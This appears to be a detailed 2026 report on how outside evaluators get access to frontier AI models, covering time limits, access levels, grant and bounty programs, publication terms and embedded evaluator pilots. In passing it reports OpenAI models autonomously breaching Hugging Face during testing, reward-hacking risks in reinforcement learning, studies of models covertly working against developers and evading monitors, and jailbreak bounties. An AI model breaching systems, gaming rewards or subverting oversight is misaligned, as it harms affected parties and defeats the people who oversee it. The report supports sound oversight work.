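The periods for Anthropic's models are all about a week or less, while those for OpenAI's range from six days to three weeks. OpenAI may therefore have given evaluators more time, but the comparison is weak because the evaluators differ, many periods are undisclosed, and some evaluators may have stopped before their access ended. The list has only one entry for Google, from 2024, which gives "a number of weeks" for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

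Some testers told Axios that they now get far less time to test models before release, in some cases days instead of weeks. The table shows no steady decline, but it covers too few models to refute their claim.

In a few days, evaluators can run tests they already have, but they can't design many new ones. Apollo Research received one version of Claude Opus 4.6 on January 24, 2026, and a second on January 26, ahead of the model's release on February 5. Apollo concluded that the experiments it needed would take significant time to develop, and declined to give a formal assessment. AISI had three working days with the same model. Running the 500-task test around the clock for those three days would have allowed only 864 attempts at the lower cap, fewer than two per task.

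Short deadlines also limit the conclusions a finished test can support. Brundage and colleagues give an example of a justified conclusion: a three-week evaluation through an API found no evidence that the system could reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. Such a test can't rule out abilities that appear only after sophisticated elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools and extra training that bring out a model's full performance.

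A late result also leaves the developer little time to act. SecureBio delivered its final report on GPT-6.2 Astra four days before the public release. It was able to report the weak refusals in time for a fix partly because OpenAI had given it access three weeks before launch. But if testing starts much earlier, the developer may still be changing the model, and the version that outsiders examine may differ from the one it releases.

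An evaluator without enough money couldn't make full use of a longer testing period. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a harder cybersecurity test would require buying knowledge of unpublished software flaws, at $50,000 to $100,000 each. Brundage and colleagues estimate very roughly that even a limited audit, lasting from several weeks to a few months, costs $300,000 to $600,000.

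### Three levels of access

In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues proposed three access levels to help developers and evaluators state more precisely what a test involved. Each level covers all three parts of access, and each higher level includes everything in the one below.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Black-box, with helpful-only versions, chain of thought and the ability to switch filters off | Grey-box, with fine-tuning, log-probabilities and the filters' responses | White-box, with activations, gradients and full access to the filters |
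| Information | Minimal, such as the model's standing instructions and the topics in its training data | Substantial, including how the developer ran its own tests | Comprehensive, including full internal reports and a detailed breakdown of the training data |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Benefit | Finds obvious vulnerabilities | Gives better estimates of a model's full ability and allows more targeted attacks on its safeguards | Gives the most accurate results and can reveal behavior that outputs alone would hide |
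| Security cost | Lowest, though a malicious evaluator could misuse a helpful-only model | Evaluators could work out parts of the design, and leaked attack methods could help criminals | Highest, because evaluators might reconstruct parts of the model or even its weights |
| Suggested use | Minor updates and low-risk models | Releases with a large jump in ability | Step changes in ability, or releases that depend on the test result |

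The first level's time requirement, which follows European Union guidance, is longer than any testing period in the previous table. METR came closest to meeting it with GPT-5, which it first received four weeks before release. Its evaluation took three weeks, and it isn't clear whether METR kept access until release.

Charnock and colleagues thought leading developers could already offer the second level of access. They knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box methods on a closed model. Outside evaluators have since gained deeper access, notably through embedded assessments. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI signed four outside groups for these assessments on November 16.

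A single level can be misleading when a developer's access terms are mixed. A developer might provide log-probabilities and fine-tuning, which belong to the second level, but allow only five days, which is too short for even the first. The paper acknowledges that developers may offer different depths of model access, information and time. Reporting the three separately is more useful for comparing developers.

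Evaluators also need information on how to set up a model, because its score depends heavily on its harness, the software that gives it tools and manages its work. OpenAI gave METR a setup guide for its Codex harness along with GPT-5.6 Sol. Without such help, an evaluator may set the model up badly and mistake the poor result for a lack of ability.

### Conditions by developer

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) has the best side-by-side comparison of testing conditions. It uses evidence up to June 3, drawn from public documents and a survey of companies about outside testing before release.

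| | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Muse Spark | Claude Opus 4.7 |
| Longest continuous access | More than 2 weeks, up to 3 | More than 2 weeks, up to 3 | No answer | No answer |
| Deepest access | Helpful-only or base model, no filters | Filters off in the evaluator's field | Helpful-only or base model, no filters | No answer |
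| Query caps | Higher than the public's | Higher than the public's | Higher than the public's | No answer |

Google DeepMind's survey answer on filters suggests that it gave evaluators shallower access than OpenAI and Meta did. It chose the option of a model with its filters off over the deeper option of a helpful-only or base model, which lacks refusal training. Its evaluators may therefore have met refusals that OpenAI's and Meta's evaluators could avoid, which would make Gemini's dangerous abilities harder to measure.

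The answers about time and filters describe the best access that any evaluator received. SecureBio had eight days with GPT-5.5, but OpenAI could still answer "more than two weeks" because another evaluator had that long. The answers about query caps are even vaguer, because no company gave a number. All three that answered chose "elevated but capped", which could describe either speed in the 500-task example, so the test could take 42 hours or 17 days. OpenAI and Google DeepMind added that the rate can depend on what is technically feasible.

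Anthropic left these questions blank, which doesn't show that its conditions were worse. According to its published documents, AISI tested Claude Opus 4.7 before release and could read the model's full chain of thought when looking for misaligned behavior. The Future of Life Institute found no details of such conditions at xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba or Mistral, and Z.ai said it had commissioned no outside testing before release.

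For models with public weights, such as DeepSeek's, most of these limits disappear on release day. Evaluators' speed then depends on their own hardware rather than the developer's rate limits, though a 5-billion-token test may still be expensive.

Meta said outside testing of Muse Spark ended before the model was in broad use within the company, whereas OpenAI said outside testing of GPT-5.5 ended after broad internal use had begun. OpenAI's evaluators could still influence the public release, but their results came too late to inform the decision to let staff use the model widely.

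### Why developers set these limits

Developers have good reasons to restrict the deepest access. Charnock and colleagues cite research that used log-probabilities to work out hidden details of a model's size and design, and other work suggesting that access to activations and gradients could help an evaluator recover parameters or even the full weights. An evaluator who works for several companies might also unintentionally pass one company's technical knowledge to another.

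Misuse is also a concern, even when evaluators are honest. A leaked list of successful jailbreaks would help criminals, and the test itself can go wrong. In July 2026, Axios reported that OpenAI's models had autonomously breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during safety testing. Before giving an outside group a version of such a model without safeguards, a developer can reasonably ask whether the group could contain it.

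Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage most of these risks. Evaluators can work through an API that never releases the weights, use accounts that expire automatically, or test on the company's premises. More secure arrangements are less mature. Brundage and colleagues describe a trial with Anthropic and AISI that used secure enclaves (protected areas of a computer chip) to keep the model private from the evaluator and the test questions private from the developer. The trial has so far covered only small systems that aren't in commercial use.

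Security is a weaker reason for low rate limits and short deadlines. An approved evaluator who already has a helpful-only model could misuse it in the first week, so a third week adds relatively little danger. More queries make a model easier to copy, but a nondisclosure agreement and monitoring can reduce that risk, and a company can set a high cap instead of allowing unlimited queries.

Capacity is the stronger reason, since every outside test takes up computing power and staff time, and a long one may delay a release. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that the underlying problem behind short testing periods and limited API access is that companies give access voluntarily and evaluators have to stay on good terms with them. Both explanations can be true, because a company short of computing power can easily cut what it gives evaluators, who have no right to it. Raising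 the cap in the 500-task example from 200,000 to 2 million tokens a minute would require only more computing power for about two days, with no new security technology.

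## Who gets into researcher access programs

A researcher without a private agreement can still apply to a developer's researcher access program, usually for free API credits. OpenAI and Anthropic run such programs for safety research, and Google DeepMind funds safety research through grants.

### From application to renewal

OpenAI explains its process in the most detail. Its Researcher Access Program takes people affiliated with a university or other research organization, and nonprofits that do research, in countries where OpenAI offers its API. OpenAI particularly encourages applicants who are early in their careers or short of money. It lists topics it wants to support, including how people could misuse its models and what kinds of red teaming would help developers. Staff check whether the proposal fits the program's priorities and whether the applicant and institution are genuine, according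 to OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ*.

OpenAI reviews applications in March, June, September and December, and successful applicants get their credits about four to six weeks after a review ends. Someone who applied in late April to test the then-new GPT-5.5 would have waited for the June review and probably received credits in late July or August. OpenAI had a newer model, GPT-5.6, by July 9.

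An OpenAI grant is worth up to $1,000 and expires after 12 months. OpenAI doesn't extend grants or let researchers transfer them when they change universities. Researchers who need more money submit a new application describing their progress so far.

The credits don't raise a researcher's rate limit, which takes a separate request. OpenAI tells participants that its usage policies still apply and sends anyone it has suspended by mistake to the ordinary appeals form. It therefore invites proposals on red teaming while forbidding customers to circumvent its safeguards. A grantee could argue that an approved project is no longer "unsolicited" safety testing, but OpenAI doesn't say so, and it would be wise to get written confirmation before testing.

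Anthropic's External Researcher Access Program covers AI safety and alignment topics that the company considers high priority. In 2024, Anthropic asked applicants for two or three sentences about their research plan and links to their most relevant alignment work (*How can I access the Claude API for alignment research purposes?*). This was easier for established researchers than for newcomers, who would have had little to link to.

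Anthropic's usage policy also still applies. Anthropic says this most explicitly in its separate AI for Science program, where it tells red-teamers that it will act whenever an organization's prompts reach its "violation rate thresholds". A jailbreaking study could reach such a threshold quickly because most of its prompts break the policy.

### Which developers have a program

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) compares the published terms of access programs from nine companies and funders as of December 2025. None of the programs renewed automatically. It lists the duration and publication terms of OpenAI's program as undisclosed, but OpenAI's application page gives a 12-month limit and refers applicants to a sharing and publication policy.

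| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | Researcher Access Program | External Researcher Access Program | AI Safety Research Fund |
| Eligibility | Affiliated researchers and research nonprofits | Safety and alignment researchers | Academics, independent researchers and nonprofits |
| Support | Up to $1,000 in credits | Usually $1,000 in credits | Grants from a fund of $5–15 million a year |
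| Duration | 12 months | One project | Not stated |
| Models | Public models | Public models | Possible further access by agreement |
| Exemption from usage policy | No | No | Not stated |
| Publication terms | Separate policy | Not disclosed | Not stated |
| Who chooses | OpenAI | Anthropic | Not stated |

The details of Google DeepMind's fund come from the Future of Life Institute, which took them from an outside directory of grants, so they are less certain than the rest. If they are right, the fund is the only one of the three programs that might give successful applicants more than the public can buy, and the only one that lists independent researchers as eligible.

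The institute found no dedicated grants for outside safety research at Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba or Mistral. This matters less at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, because anyone can download their leading models. DeepSeek also publishes intermediate versions from training, which let researchers study how a model's behavior developed. Alibaba keeps its strongest model closed but releases weaker ones. Meta and xAI offer neither a program nor the weights of their current flagship models, so most outsiders have to pay the full price to test them.

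xAI does make exceptions for testers it selects. In its August 2025 risk framework, xAI (2025) said it might let its models answer otherwise forbidden requests from "trusted third-party safety auditors" and some large business customers. This is a more useful permission than $1,000 in credits, but only for auditors whom xAI already trusts.

### What $1,000 buys

OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety grants are still $1,000 each, the same amount that the Future of Life Institute's *Providing Deep Model Access to Safety Researchers* recorded in 2025. The number of tokens a grant buys depends on the model and on the mix of input and output tokens, which have different prices. At an average price of $5 per million tokens, for example, a grant would buy 200 million.

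Take first the researcher with 200 dangerous requests who tries each one in its original wording and in 20 others. If a request and its answer use 2,000 tokens together, the cost is:

200 × 21 × 2,000 = 8.4 million tokens, or $42

The grant would pay for this more than 20 times over. But the 500-task software test would use 5 billion tokens, which would cost $25,000. The grant would cover 4% of that, or 200 attempts, fewer than one per task. If the researcher saw no sabotage in those 200 attempts, the 95% upper bound on its rate would be about 1.5%, compared with 0.06% if she saw none in the full test. The grant would cover the full test only if tokens cost 20 cents per million or less.

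The grants more than cover jailbreaking studies, which the usage policies forbid without approval, but are far too small for the long tasks that show how a model behaves when it works unsupervised.

### Larger grants and special access for scientists

Both companies spend much more on people who use their models for science. Anthropic's AI for Science program used to offer up to $20,000 in credits for six months. In August 2026, the company raised the maximum to $50,000 per project, according to its *Expanding support for scientists*. At $5 per million tokens, $50,000 would pay for the 500-task test twice.

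Some safety projects might qualify, since the program's fields include computer science. But applicants must pass a biosecurity screening, and under the August rules Anthropic chooses the winners "in its sole discretion". When the program began, it excluded applicants from countries including China, Russia and Iran, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches "AI for Science" grant program*.

OpenAI plans to give 100,000 researchers free use of ChatGPT's advanced features as part of a $250 million science initiative, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI opens new ChatGPT for Academic Researchers program to 100,000 scientists* (2026). Applicants must be faculty or postdoctoral researchers who have published in a relevant field in the past three years, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*. A ChatGPT subscription is little help to someone who needs to send thousands of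 test requests through an API.

Biologists can also apply to Anthropic for model access that they can't buy. Anthropic's Fable models block professional questions about biology and drug development, and in August the company limited most biologists and chemists to its Opus-class models. The company is setting up a program with the US government that gives vetted life scientists access to Mythos-class models, and it has enrolled the first participants. Like Anthropic's two verification programs, this one is for people who use Claude in their work rather than test its safeguards.

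In spring 2026, Anthropic gave three outside groups a different kind of special access, which it describes in *Enabling independent research* (2026). METR and labs at Stanford and Oxford each studied about 250,000 conversations between users and Claude. Anthropic could review their work only for user privacy, confidential information, accuracy and anything that would help people break its rules. Otherwise the groups were free to publish, even if the results were inconvenient for the company. Neither safety-credit program promises this freedom as clearly.

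The groups still depended on Anthropic's equipment. They wrote questions for Claude to answer about each conversation and saw only the resulting categories and percentages. Because each new dataset needed a privacy review, they had to refine their questions on a public collection of chats. Some questions that worked there gave misleading categories on the real data. Anthropic also altered or removed categories that described how users had evaded its safeguards. These changes affected less than 5% of each study.

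### Designing a test without controlling the equipment

Adan and colleagues, who studied this kind of dependence, distinguish design authority (deciding what to test and how to score it) from infrastructure authority (controlling the computing power, data, funding and model access). They consider an evaluation independent if the evaluators can use their own judgment, publish freely, repeat their tests and keep working over time.

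One study searched for African AI evaluation projects from November 2022 to December 2025, assessed 47 sources in detail and kept 12 projects. Three researchers independently coded each project using public documents, then settled disagreements by discussion.

| Project | What it did | Design | Infrastructure | Independence of African participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual joint exercise | Kenya's institute analyzed answers in Kiswahili | External | External | None |
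| Agentic joint exercise | Kenya's institute wrote fraud and phishing tasks | Shared | External | Minimal |
| Georgia Tech and Google Research | Tested medical models on African herbal remedies | External | External | Not assessed |
| Barcelona ultrasound study | Tested an image model on scans from five countries | External | External | Not assessed |
| Uhura | Translated science and truthfulness tests | African-led | External | Partial |
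| AfroBench | Combined 22 datasets in 64 languages | African-led | External | Partial |
| IrokoBench | Translated three tests into 17 languages | African-led | External | Partial |
| Qhala | Criticized OpenAI's HealthBench | African-led | None used | Critique only |
| Rwandan-led review | Reviewed studies of AI in universities | African-led | None used | Analysis only |
| Lelapa AI | Built and tested a small language model | African-led | Partial | Partial |
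| Sunbird AI | Measured how much data speech recognition needs | African-led | African-led | High |
| SAfriSenti | Tested models on the sentiment of tweets | African-led | African-led | High |

Teams that designed their own tests but didn't control the infrastructure were only ever partly independent. The Uhura team, for example, chose its own tests and published its results, but it reached OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through APIs that the companies could cut off. OpenAI also supplied free credits and employed several of the coauthors. IrokoBench had to combine five short-term sources of support, including OpenAI's Researcher Access Program. More money wouldn't always have helped. The Barcelona team needed only one consumer-grade graphics card, but the African hospitals that supplied scans still had no part in the design or analysis.

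The authors acknowledge that the pattern is partly true by definition, because they count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence. The two highly independent teams also worked with models they could train themselves, so no developer controlled their access. None of the 12 projects had a highly independent team testing a closed model, so it isn't clear from this sample what such a team would need.

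To check whether the pattern only reflected a shortage of resources in Africa, the study also coded the roles of ten government institutes in three joint testing exercises between November 2024 and July 2025. This gave 29 records, one for each institute in each exercise it joined. Every institute that led an exercise also ran the models in it. Singapore and the United Kingdom led and ran models in all three exercises. Australia ran models in two, and the United States, Japan, France, Korea and the EU AI Office each ran them in one. Kenya and Canada have no documented runs. Canada is a rich country, so national income can't fully explain who got to run the models.

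Kenya's role grew, but it did not gain control of the scoring tools. In the July 2025 exercise, Kenyan staff wrote ten new tasks, but Singapore ran them and supplied the scoring rules. The automated scorers disagreed with human reviewers most often in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, and Kenyan staff were well placed to notice errors in Kiswahili.

Public documents can't show whether Kenya and Canada wanted to run models and couldn't, or had agreed to specialize, and private contracts were not available. A report may also leave out work that an institute did, and the first exercise's report names only the three leaders. Two of the joint exercises are also among the 12 African projects, so the second dataset doesn't independently confirm the first. Interviews are planned to find out how the institutes divided the work.

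### Bug bounties

A bug bounty pays outsiders who report flaws in a company's products. Unlike credits, it can also give testers permission to attack a system within stated limits.

| Program | Model behavior covered | Who can take part | Top reward | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI safety bounty | Hijacked agents and other harmful agent actions, but not jailbreaks | Researchers who apply | Not stated | Not stated |
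| OpenAI Bio Bounty | Universal jailbreaks on biological risks | Accepted applicants | $50,000 | Nondisclosure agreement |
| Anthropic security bounty | None | Researchers outside sanctioned countries | Not stated | No disclosure without written confirmation |
| Anthropic model safety bounty | Universal jailbreaks on biological risks | Private group | $35,000 | Nondisclosure agreement |
| Google AI bounty | AI abuse, including "rogue actions" | Open, with sanctions exceptions | $20,000 | Researcher sets the date after giving notice |
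| Meta | Privacy and security flaws, such as extraction of training data | Open | $30,000 | Reasonable time to investigate first |
| xAI | None | Researchers on HackerOne | $20,000 | Secret until xAI closes the report |

A universal jailbreak works consistently across many dangerous questions. In July, OpenAI (2026) doubled its reward for one from $25,000 to $50,000. OpenAI and Anthropic both keep this testing private and exclude jailbreaks from their public programs. OpenAI's public program also requires attacks that hijack a user's agent to work at least half the time. An attack that succeeded one time in ten would earn nothing, though a criminal could repeat it until it works.

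xAI's bounty explicitly excludes model behavior and AI safety issues. xAI asks people to email reports of jailbreaks to its safety team instead. 0DIN, a bounty program that Mozilla runs, accepts jailbreaks of Grok 4 except those about illicit substances or copyright. Mozilla can pay for such a report, but it can't exempt the researcher from xAI's terms.

The Future of Life Institute found no public bounty at DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba or Mistral. Its summary describes Meta's bounty as covering catastrophic risks, but its detailed entry describes the program as limited to privacy and security.

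Bounties produce less public evidence than their rewards suggest. OpenAI's nondisclosure agreement for the GPT-5.5 biology bounty covered every prompt, answer and finding. Bounties also pay for successful attacks, so even a published winning attack wouldn't show how many people had tried and failed. A developer could pay for hundreds of attacks on its models and still have no published independent test that counts toward its coverage.

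### Vetting and favoritism

Developers choose the participants, and their rules would let them favor researchers who are unlikely to embarrass them. OpenAI judges whether a project fits its own priorities. Anthropic's science program doesn't reply individually to the people it rejects, so a critic who was turned down would have no way to know whether the proposal was weak or unwelcome.

Research can favor the company that supports it even if the company selects applicants without bias. Adan and colleagues cite Meredith Whittaker's argument that researchers who depend on a company's resources feel pressure to avoid unwelcome findings even when nobody censors them. Having to reapply for every grant could add to that pressure. However, none of the 12 African projects lost its credits over a result, and researchers at Qhala criticized OpenAI's benchmark without using any company's resources.

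Developers need to vet some applicants. Someone with a model that answers advanced biology questions could misuse it, and free credits attract fraud. These risks justify checking applicants' identities, competence and intentions, but not preferring one research topic over another. Any organization that gives away money will favor some topics to some extent, however.

Bias in choosing who gets $1,000 in credits does little harm, because a rejected critic can buy the same access. Places in Anthropic's biology program or a private bounty aren't for sale, so if the developer picks only friendly researchers for them, its critics can't run the same tests at all. Outside reviewers would therefore be most useful in choosing those participants.

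## Testing by private agreement with the developer

Credits and bounties mostly help people test models that are already sold commercially. To test other models, an outside evaluator usually needs a private agreement with the developer, which sets what the evaluator may examine, who pays, and how much the public may learn afterward.

### What evaluators sign

OpenAI published excerpts from its contracts with pre-release testers in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). The testers sign nondisclosure agreements. They may use their results in noncommercial research, but OpenAI must first review any publication and approve it in writing. OpenAI says it checks for confidential information and factual errors, and it lists reports by METR, Apollo Research and Irregular that were published after such a review.

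The excerpts define confidential information broadly, to include OpenAI's unreleased models, their outputs and anything an evaluator discovers by using them. A model counts as unreleased if OpenAI hasn't launched it by the proposed publication date, so evaluators can discuss a model more easily after its launch. But the definition also covers unreleased versions of a released model, so results from a helpful-only version would stay confidential even after the launch. Tests on such versions reveal the most about a model's dangerous abilities, and OpenAI keeps more control over them than over any other tests.

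One excerpt from an agreement with OpenAI makes the agreement's terms confidential, so an evaluator bound by it couldn't tell readers what access the contract ruled out unless OpenAI agreed. Another excerpt ends the duty of secrecy after two years, except for trade secrets, but by then the tested model is usually obsolete.

OpenAI offers all its outside assessors payment in money or API credits, though some decline it. Payment doesn't depend on the results, but that doesn't show whether OpenAI would give a harsh critic another contract.

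The developer also chooses whom to invite. In survey answers published by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI said it had worked with the American and British government institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs. METR and Apollo Research were also among the four groups that OpenAI invited to work inside the company in November 2026. Some repetition is natural because experienced evaluators are scarce, but the same few organizations have a lot to lose if they fall out with OpenAI.

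OpenAI sometimes asks outsiders to review its methods rather than run their own tests. To estimate the worst case for gpt-oss, an open-weight model, it fine-tuned the model for dangerous biology and cyber tasks and asked outsiders to critique the procedure. Few groups outside the major labs could have repeated the experiment. OpenAI later reported which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others, so readers can judge the disagreements.

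### Models the public cannot buy

Anthropic offers its Claude Mythos models only to users it approves, so it also decides who can test them. Researchers who have tested one of Anthropic's Fable models through an ordinary account can't repeat the test on Mythos without that approval. Approved users still need Anthropic's authorization to attack the models' safeguards. AISI, a government institute, didn't get to test Mythos 5.1 before its launch.

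A limited release could also restrict what evaluators can publish. OpenAI's 2025 contracts define a model as non-public until OpenAI releases it to the general public. If OpenAI sold a model only to vetted customers, it would arguably remain non-public for as long as the restriction lasted, and evaluators would need written permission to publish its outputs.

Companies keep other models for their own staff only. In its pilot at OpenAI, Transluce can examine at least one such model but can't publish any results about these models. The complete findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Testing internal models this way could therefore change what OpenAI does without adding to the published independent tests of its models.

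METR's *Frontier Risk Report* gives the public some information about companies' internal models. METR wrote a private report for each of the four participating companies. Each company approved which of its non-public information METR could disclose, and METR then wrote the public report. The exercise assessed companies instead of individual models, and METR designed it to be repeated at intervals, whether or not a company is about to release a model.

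### The September pledges

Apollo Research cites the July breach of Hugging Face as an argument for embedding, because the problem behind it arose long before there was a final version to test. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every internal use of a model, and nobody can check those through an API.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every leading AI company give a team of embedded evaluators ongoing, "employee-like access". The evaluators would verify safety practices, report incidents and help assess both the training process and the finished models. In a passage quoted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), Amodei compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks, and said Anthropic would go ahead alone if necessary. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman,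 made a similar promise on September 12.

Within a week, more than 100 people had signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter that set out what a credible arrangement would need. The signatories, who included the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, asked for at least these conditions:

- Evaluators keep full editorial control. AI companies don't own or govern them, do other significant business with them, or pay them according to what they find.
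- Each company brings in several organizations with different expertise and lets them disclose their disagreements.
- Evaluators can publish their methods, findings and terms of access, and can speak directly to the company's board. Redactions are limited in time and only protect critical interests such as intellectual property, privacy and security.
- Companies don't retaliate against unflattering findings, and evaluators have funding that doesn't depend on pleasing them.
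- Evaluators get the same access as highly privileged employees, including private conversations with relevant staff.

Several signatories work for METR, SecureBio or Transluce. They know from experience what an evaluator needs, but their organizations would also benefit from better access terms.

The letter cites statements in favor of embedding from Amodei, Altman, Elon Musk of xAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft, but none from anyone at Meta. These statements, all posted on X, are weak evidence of what the companies will do. A chief executive can support embedded evaluators without deciding how many to admit, what they may read or whether they may publish. Anthropic also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), companies pledged in the accord to work with independent outside auditors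 or evaluators, which a company could do without embedding any of them.

OpenAI gave more detail on September 22. It wanted outsiders to check its safety cases (structured arguments that it adequately manages the risks of a given activity), examine whether its training rewards deception, and attack its safeguards with grey-box access. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, developers would get time to fix problems before evaluators published them and could request redactions.

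Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify specific safety claims by the developer. It warns that embedding evaluators "may not amount to much" if they lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on what the company decides to build.

### The fight over publication

According to two unnamed people in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI privately sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish. Anthropic's Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had endorsed "editorial independence".

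The companies feared that evaluators working in their offices would carry trade secrets to rivals. The negotiators discussed having company employees observe the evaluators and barring evaluators from working inside two companies at once. A third person told Reuters that some of what a company considers crucial intellectual property can also matter for judging risk. For example, if AI greatly speeds up a company's research, both competitors and people worried about AI that improves itself would want to know how.

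Both companies wanted strict control until at least October 5, the two sources said, but by October 8 Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) also summarizes the companies' replies. Anthropic said the account didn't fit all of its work, because evaluators it has worked with before control their own methods, findings and publications. It keeps the right to review and sign off on new firms' reports while those firms learn how its models work. A new evaluator therefore has less freedom at Anthropic than METR does, even if it is equally competent.

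OpenAI told Reuters that it didn't want to approve whole reports. It said that it usually removes secret details and that evaluators can tell readers when it has made large cuts. These statements seem to conflict with its 2025 contracts, which required written approval before any publication, unless OpenAI had changed its position by October.

Stan also mentions a contract, seen by Reuters, under which review firms can publish confidential details without the company's consent. That would be far more generous than the terms METR, Apollo Research and Transluce have described.

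### METR at Anthropic

On October 15, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving METR employee-like access. Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and can use internal tools, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026). Anthropic can't veto their conclusions, according to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026), but it can require them to redact some sensitive findings (EconoTimes, 2026).

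Under Anthropic's criteria, evaluators cannot hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the financial criterion more easily than the operational one because its team uses Anthropic's equipment and offices.

Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture, and has had early discussions with Hugging Face. In September it named Faculty, Accenture's AI arm, as its first embedded evaluator. According to the web address of an earlier article that Stan links to, Anthropic is paying the firm and admitted that this "is not how it should work".

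Even without a veto, a company can remove important evidence from a report. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published three weeks after the October announcement, examines how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it made the cuts to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

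METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether any finding depended significantly on it. It published a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very uncertain about it. Another expert might have read it differently, but outsiders can't check the interpretation. The report still prompted concern about how close the leading companies are to AI that builds more powerful AI by itself, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

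### Four pilots at OpenAI

OpenAI announced its own embedded assessments on November 16. Each group has a different subject.

| Evaluator | Staff and time | Subject | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six people for four months | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Rules on which employees it can talk to and what it can publish from those talks |
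| METR | Two planned assessments | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, then its monitoring systems | One training run in the first phase |
| Transluce | Embedded staff for six weeks | OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and similar behavior | No published results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Interpretability researchers | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers |

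Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful results, and it can teach the model to cheat if cheating earns the reward. METR will be able to sample versions of the model from different stages of the training run, read records of what the model did, and see what OpenAI's monitors caught. According to OpenAI's announcement, quoted by Mowshowitz, METR can set its own priorities within the run. OpenAI and METR have only a preliminary agreement for the monitoring assessment.

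Apollo Research will test the claims that training didn't reward subversion, that strong tests don't provoke it, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. For the first stage, OpenAI is providing training data, records of changes to the training, and access to researchers who can explain them. Apollo will publish one report on training incentives and another on the remaining claims. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work essential to the pilot.

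The rules on conversations are stricter. Suppose an OpenAI engineer tells an Apollo evaluator that a monitoring system missed a week of internal use. If OpenAI hasn't pre-approved the engineer, the evaluator has to involve the company before discussing it in any depth. Apollo can publish what the engineer said only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, for example from the monitoring records. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

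This protects OpenAI from published rumors, which is reasonable. But engineers who want to raise a problem discreetly may decide not to, because their employer will learn that they talked.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Von Arx considers interviews important because staff can point out what an evaluator has missed. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said evaluators can ask to speak to people it hasn't pre-approved.

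Transluce agrees with part of the criticism. It wrote before the pilot began that its access was "not comparable to" an employee's. It plans a fuller assessment with broader access in early 2027, but hasn't settled the details. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots because nobody forced OpenAI to start them, but thinks they clearly fall short of Altman's promise. He reports that former OpenAI safety researchers went further and called the conditions unacceptable.

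*Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out OpenAI's rules for the pilots, which include disclosure of conflicts of interest and "cool off periods". OpenAI also screens Transluce's staff for conflicts, security and confidentiality. Screening can keep out someone about to join a competitor, but it also gives OpenAI a say over which people examine it.

Goodfire's independence is harder to assess. Mowshowitz cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down, which suggests that Goodfire isn't desperate to please OpenAI. But the open letter would exclude evaluators that do other significant business with the developer, and Goodfire's main task is to help OpenAI's researchers improve their models.

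### Publication rights compared

The terms have changed since 2025, mainly in what evaluators may reveal about their own restrictions.

| Agreement | Developer | What the developer can hold back | What else the terms provide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-release contracts, 2025 | OpenAI | Anything it hasn't approved in writing | The terms can be confidential |
| *Frontier Risk Report*, early 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI | Its own non-public information | METR writes a private report for each company first |
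| METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | OpenAI | Conclusions about risk that depend on non-public information | METR can disclose that OpenAI has this right |
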